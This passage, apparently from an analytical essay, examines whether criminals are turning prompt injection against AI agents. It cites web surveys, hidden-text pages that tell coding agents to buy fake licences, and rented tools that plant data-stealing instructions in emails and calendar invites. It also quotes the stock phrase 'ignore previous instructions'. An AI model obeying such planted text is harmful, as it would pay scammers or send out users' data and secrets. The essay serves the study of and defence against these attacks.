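Some criminals do not pay for the computing their attacks use. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack program that looks for unprotected AI models on the internet and uses them to plan break-ins. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Symantec researchers captured these instructions with a decoy made to look like an unprotected AI service.

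If the preparation in the illustrative campaign cost $2,000 instead of $20,000, the break-even density would fall from 5.25% to 0.75%. This objection is serious because a threshold calculated from last year's costs may be far too high.

Besides finding the words, F includes setting up a way to collect and sell what the thief steals, and cheaper computing does little to help him recruit money mules or prevent refunds. Cheap AI also makes other crimes more profitable. The program that Symantec captured tried to steal databases and install software that mines cryptocurrency, without manipulating anyone's agent. If such alternatives earned a criminal an extra 2 cents per message, the break-even density would be 5.75% even with the cheaper preparation, slightly higher than at the start.

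### Defenders respond to losses

Companies can raise the threshold once attacks begin to hurt them. Anthropic improved the safeguards around Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, which reduced the success rate of browser attacks from 7.6% to 1.4%. A reduction of this size would raise the break-even density in the example from 5.25% to about 28%. Banks and wallet providers can also lower c by delaying suspicious payments, whichever model the agent uses.

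A profitable campaign may therefore stop making money within weeks, as customers complain and makers respond. But makers can't update the models that companies download and run themselves. The two such models in the table of success rates, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, also did worst.

Agents are more convenient when users have to approve fewer actions. According to wunderwuzzi, Claude Code has started in auto mode by default since mid-August 2026, so a classifier makes approval decisions that would otherwise fall to the user. This may be safer than asking a tired user to approve every step, but no person checks an injection that gets past the classifier.

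Criminals also keep their tools after a fix. If $15,000 of the $20,000 went into software for collecting and selling what they stole, the next campaign would need only $5,000 for new wording. Its break-even density would be 1.5% if injections succeeded as often as before. If the makers had reduced the success rate as much as Anthropic did for Opus 4.5, the break-even density would be about 8%, and the gang would need more agents to attack or more valuable ones.

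## Whether attacks have followed the spread of agents

If criminals are following the spread of agents, most of their injections should be in places where suitable agents will read them, and should be written to obtain whatever pays best. The estimates in the previous section put coding agents closest to being worth a mass attack and office copilots furthest from it. Surveys of the open web find almost no injections written to obtain secrets or payments. The collections from which people install skills and tools for their agents fit the expected pattern better.

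### What hidden text on web pages asks for

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". They took the pages from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and added about 3,300 matches from two services that scan internet servers. They checked all 31,206 matches and discarded about half as harmless, such as tutorials on prompt injection, which left 15,387 injections. About one page in 124,000 in Common Crawl contained an injection.

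The researchers sorted the injections by purpose. Some have more than one, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Injections | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil the output or do damage | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect personal details or copyright | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Expose a bot | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task for another |
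| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Obtain data | 13 | Reveal the system's instructions |

Only four injections were requests for secrets. Another 157, part of the first row, were attempts to run destructive commands, such as deleting a database. The researchers drew their categories from the injections themselves, so the lack of a payments category suggests that requests for payment were very rare or absent.

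Google published a similar study of Common Crawl in April 2026. Software searched for common injection phrases, Google's Gemini model judged whether each one was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. They found pranks, instructions for summarizing a page, attempts to promote businesses, and text meant to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections sought to steal data or delete files, but these were crude and many looked like experiments by site owners. Google concluded that attackers were not yet using the more advanced published methods at scale.

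Google also found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no totals, so the increase could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google makes agents, so it has a reason to present the web as safe enough for them, but it also predicts that these attacks will soon grow in scale and sophistication.

In the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint published its own examples. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, an AI-written summary, says that Forcepoint found ten injections on live websites, including some that sought payments or API keys (the secrets that programs use to access online services). The summary cites the injections' shared wording as a sign of organized attackers. That is weak evidence, because people also copy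 pranks. Khodayari and colleagues traced 95% of the injections they studied to 54 templates, and the most common one asks for random numbers.

### Why promotion is more common than theft

Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found are aimed at crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk and usually can't spend money or open a mailbox. Site operators had planted about 80% of the injections in Common Crawl on their own sites, often to stop AI companies from using the content. Most of these operators are not criminals looking for agents to steal from.

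Those who planted injections for profit mostly sought better rankings or reviews. Injections that promote something outnumbered those that seek data by more than 100 to one. If an AI search assistant recommends a seller's shop, the seller makes money through ordinary sales and needs neither a money mule nor an agent with any authority. This fits the economic argument, since the sellers chose common targets and an easy way to cash out, but it resembles dishonest advertising more than theft.

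Fraudsters also use injections to reach people. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, documents a scam page with hidden text meant to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve the page. Approval would put the scam in front of people, even though the reviewing system itself had no money to steal.

The few injections meant to obtain data or run commands mainly targeted customer-support agents, which can often access company records. Some attackers evidently know which agents have authority, but very few had acted on that knowledge by October 2025.

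Most of the injections would also fail. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. Closed commercial models followed the hidden instruction in 0.6% of trials. Small open models did so in 8% when they received the page as plain text.

### Pages that tell agents to pay

By July 2026, attackers had begun asking agents for payment. The security company Zscaler described a website that posed as documentation for a piece of Python software. The attacker had filled the site with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help would find it. In hidden text, the attacker told the agent it could fix an error by buying a $3 licence, and gave a card-payment link and a cryptocurrency wallet address. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page displayed a fake licence key. The attacker had ten code repositories that linked to similar sites.

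A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The attacker used hidden text to tell AI systems to rank the fake site first, rather than to make an immediate payment.

A $3 charge would fall below almost any spending limit, and the owner might never notice it. But a thief who had spent $20,000 on preparation, as in the earlier illustrative campaign, would need nearly 6,700 such payments to recover it. The thief in this attack may have spent far less, because fake pages cost little to make. The attack also needs an agent that can both write code and make payments, and few agents can do both.

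Zscaler does not show that any agent paid. The wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the $3 licence fee, and Zscaler suspects that the attacker had used it in earlier scams. Mascellino notes that the attacker also used the site to try to cheat human developers, so even a $3 payment would not prove that an agent had sent it.

To test whether the trick could work, Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, but no real money. It tried 26 models, and four of them, two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini, made the payment. The test doesn't show what share of agents in use would pay, and most of those can't pay for anything. Zscaler, which sells a product that detects such pages, still describes the result as "measurable real-world impact".

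### Injection tools for rent

In July 2026 Proofpoint, which sells email security, reported in *Notes from Underground* that it had found advertisements on closed criminal forums for software that writes injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), a trade press article published in August, also reported that criminals were developing injection tools, but it relied on Proofpoint's report, so the two count as one finding.

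The samples that Proofpoint shows all seek data or passwords:

- An email asks for financial data in white text on a white background.
- A PDF file tells the agent to send every spreadsheet to a certain address. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would read the part of the file that contains this text.
- A calendar invitation asks for financial data to be uploaded and the instruction then deleted. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so an agent could read it before the owner accepts.
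- An advertisement asks, in the description of an image, for passwords stored on the user's computer.

The first three target agents that read mail and office files. These agents are fairly common but hard to profit from, so the sellers are following the number of agents more closely than the value of what agents can do.

Cheap rental could change the calculation. If $150 replaced the whole $20,000 of preparation in the illustrative campaign, the break-even density would fall from 5.25% to

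(0.001 + 150/1,000,000)/0.40 ≈ 0.29%

This assumes that the rented text works on one agent in 100 and that the thief already has a way to collect and sell what he steals. Criminals' claims about their products are a poor basis for either assumption. For example, criminals advertise an AI tool called GhostGPT, but the security company Rapid7 says there is little independent verification of its capabilities, as with many such tools.

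The advertisements show interest in injection, and the samples suggest that somebody is testing it. Proofpoint has not seen criminals use it regularly or on a large scale. It suspects that they have too little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. In the break-even formula, r is the income a criminal gives up by switching from deceiving people to injection.

### Skills and tool servers

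Skills and tool servers are a good way for attackers to reach agents because nearly everyone who installs one has an agent, as the previous section noted. A tool server is a program that gives an agent more tools, usually through the MCP standard.

Ox Security's survey of 542,207 software components, which ran from July to October 2026, also covered ordinary npm and Python packages. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, besides the 26% of flagged skills mentioned earlier, Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the tool servers it had flagged as suspicious. In tool poisoning, the hostile instructions are in a tool's description. Both percentages are shares of flagged components only, and the magazine does not report how many Ox flagged. If Ox had flagged 1,000 out of 100,000 skills, for example, 26% of the flagged skills would be 260, or 0.26% of the total.

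Infosecurity Magazine adds that 44% of the skills, apparently also a share of those flagged, told agents to send data out. None ran code on installation, compared with 16% of the flagged tool servers, so the author of a malicious skill seems to rely on the agent to carry out the attack. OX Security sells software that helps companies check their code, so it benefits from concern about components like these.

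Two other security vendors reported problems as a share of everything they scanned. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub, a public collection, and found critical problems in 534, or about 13%. Its human reviewers singled out 76, or 1.9% of the total. Island found signs of hidden instructions or manipulated output in about 3.3% of tool-server builds, though these signs don't prove an attack. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a technical report from May 2026, describes a similar scan of thousands of skills, during which its researchers observed malicious actors at work.

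The skills that Snyk's reviewers singled out were more than 2,000 times as common in ClawHub as injections in Common Crawl. The comparison is crude because Snyk counted several kinds of security problem and the web survey included pranks, but it is still the best sign that attackers concentrate on places where nearly every reader is an agent with authority. The gap may also exist because such collections are new and let almost anyone publish, which attracts ordinary malware too.

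Some of that malware does not need prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes postmark-mcp, the first malicious MCP server researchers caught in the wild. Its publisher released 15 clean versions, then added one line of code that sent data out.

### Stealing what agents hold without injection

An infostealer, such as AMOS or Dolphin X (described earlier), is malware that copies passwords, cookies and files from a computer and sends them to a criminal. An agent's configuration files can contain access tokens and are often kept in a standard folder, so an infostealer can copy them without the agent doing anything. Such thefts would show that criminals value what agents hold, even if injection played no part.

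Finding an agent's token among stolen files is weak evidence that criminals are interested in agents, because many infostealers take whole categories of files and may have taken the token by accident. Malware that searches for a particular agent's folder would be better evidence, as would criminals charging a separate price for agents' tokens. The malware in the Nx attack looked for three coding agents by name, but only to have them list files.

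Stealing the tokens that open office accounts is already a routine criminal business. Check Point Research (2026) relays an FBI warning about Kali365, a phishing service sold mainly through Telegram. It captures the tokens that keep a victim signed in to Microsoft 365, which give the criminal lasting access to email, Teams and stored files despite multi-factor login. Criminals with this access have little reason to attack the victim's Copilot, because they can already reach much of what it can search, and can read whole documents instead of the fragments that EchoLeak could send out.

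Criminals can also attack software that agents depend on. Help Net Security reports that in March 2026 someone put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that connects dozens of agent frameworks to language models. Users downloaded the compromised version nearly 47,000 times in three hours. Such software often handles the keys to paid AI services.

These cases support the premise that thieves want the access agents have.

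### Other reasons for rising counts

Researchers publish far more attacks on agents than they used to. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how Johann Rehberger published a report a day in August 2025 on flaws in products such as ChatGPT, Cursor and Claude Code. Constantin reports that four research teams broke agents in ten days in July 2026. The number of published attacks would rise steeply in both months even if no criminal had attacked an agent.

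Security advisories, which are official warnings about flaws, have the same problem. An advisory records a flaw that somebody found, whether or not a thief has used it. OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, tracks 53 agent projects, and Help Net Security reports that the workflow tool n8n had 57 advisories and Claude Code 22. Since 28 of the 53 projects are coding agents, many of the advisories would probably concern coding agents even if attackers had no preference for them.

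Articles about injection can also inflate counts of attacks that don't filter them out. Google found that most matches in a simple search for injection phrases were harmless text, such as research papers and security blogs that quote them. Such a search will return more false matches as more people write about the subject.

Sources sometimes mistake researchers' work for real attacks. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says that the campaigns Zscaler found caused financial losses, but the only agent payments Zscaler reported were in its own test, which used no real money. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) lists ForcedLeak among dangerous combinations "seen in the wild", although ForcedLeak was a flaw that researchers found and reported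 to Salesforce.

Vendors may also read too much into their own data. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all prompts observed. The report infers that indirect injection is increasing, because injections hidden in documents and web pages tend to be longer. But length is only indirect evidence, and since the count comes from Check Point's own security product, new customers or a change in its detection software could also have raised it. A Check Point blog post goes further, calling the increase consistent with indirect injection becoming "a routine attack path".

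The 32% increase Google found is harder to dismiss because Google ran the same search on several editions of the archive, so the figure would not rise just because more researchers were looking for injections. However, more people planting injections as experiments would raise it, and Google found many such experiments.

### Attacks that nobody recognizes

Counts can also be too low. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and it can't include private email, support tickets or company files, which are the most direct routes to agents with authority. A website can show its hidden text only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their survey would miss text hidden this way, injections with new wording, and most injections in languages other than English.

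Even a company that keeps good records may not be able to trace an attack. According to a Noma Security white paper cited by Help Net Security, defenders can log what an agent sends to a tool server and what comes back. With a skill, they can see when the agent loads it and perhaps that an email went out later, but they can only guess whether the two are connected.

A warning from the model does not prove that an attack failed. In six of Khodayari and colleagues' trials, the model flagged the injected instructions but followed them anyway. A company that counted every warning as a blocked attack would miss such cases.

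The public record is also skewed toward researchers' successful attacks, because thieves hide theirs. But a large wave of payment fraud would be hard to hide, because victims complain to their banks. At the British rate of online-banking fraud in 2014, about one case for every 500 users, the ten million users of Meta's Muse would report 20,000 cases a year. Thefts of $3 or of company data might escape notice. The lack of confirmed losses is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread theft of large sums through shopping agents, but much weaker evidence against theft through agents that hold records or secrets.

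### What a sound test would measure

A count of hostile web pages can't settle whether crime is following agents, because it does not show how many agents read the pages or what their owners lost. A better measure is the loss per agent in use, which has three parts:

L/n = (A/n) × (S/A) × (L/S)

Here n is the number of agents in use, A is the number of attempts that reach them, S is the number that succeed and L is the total loss. Suppose that in one year 10 million agents read a million hostile texts, 2,000 of these texts succeed, and the victims lose $400,000. The loss per agent is

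0.1 × 0.002 × $200 = $0.04

If agents become more attractive to criminals as they spread, attempts per agent should rise. If losses and the number of agents both doubled in a year, crime would only have kept pace with adoption. If malicious texts increased by 32% while the number of agents doubled, attempts per agent would fall by about a third. Losses per agent could fall even as attempts rose if models became more resistant, so a test has to measure the number of agents, the attempts and the losses.

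Any measure of attacks also has to separate the kinds of agent. If criminals choose agents for the authority they hold, attempts per agent should be higher for coding agents than for copilots, and higher for agents that can pay without approval than for those that need it.

Researchers could measure attempted and successful attacks by running decoy agents with fake credentials, which could also encounter prompt injections that websites hide from ordinary crawlers. The decoys would have to browse, read mail and install tools as real agents do. If 10,000 decoys ran for a month and none obeyed a hostile instruction, researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of similar agents would obey one in a month.

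Data on losses has to come from the companies that can observe how agents are actually used. Card networks could count disputed purchases made by agents, and agent makers could let independent reviewers check a random sample of activity logs. They would need to use the same definitions each quarter and publish the number of agents alongside the losses, as British banking bodies did with the number of users and fraud losses.
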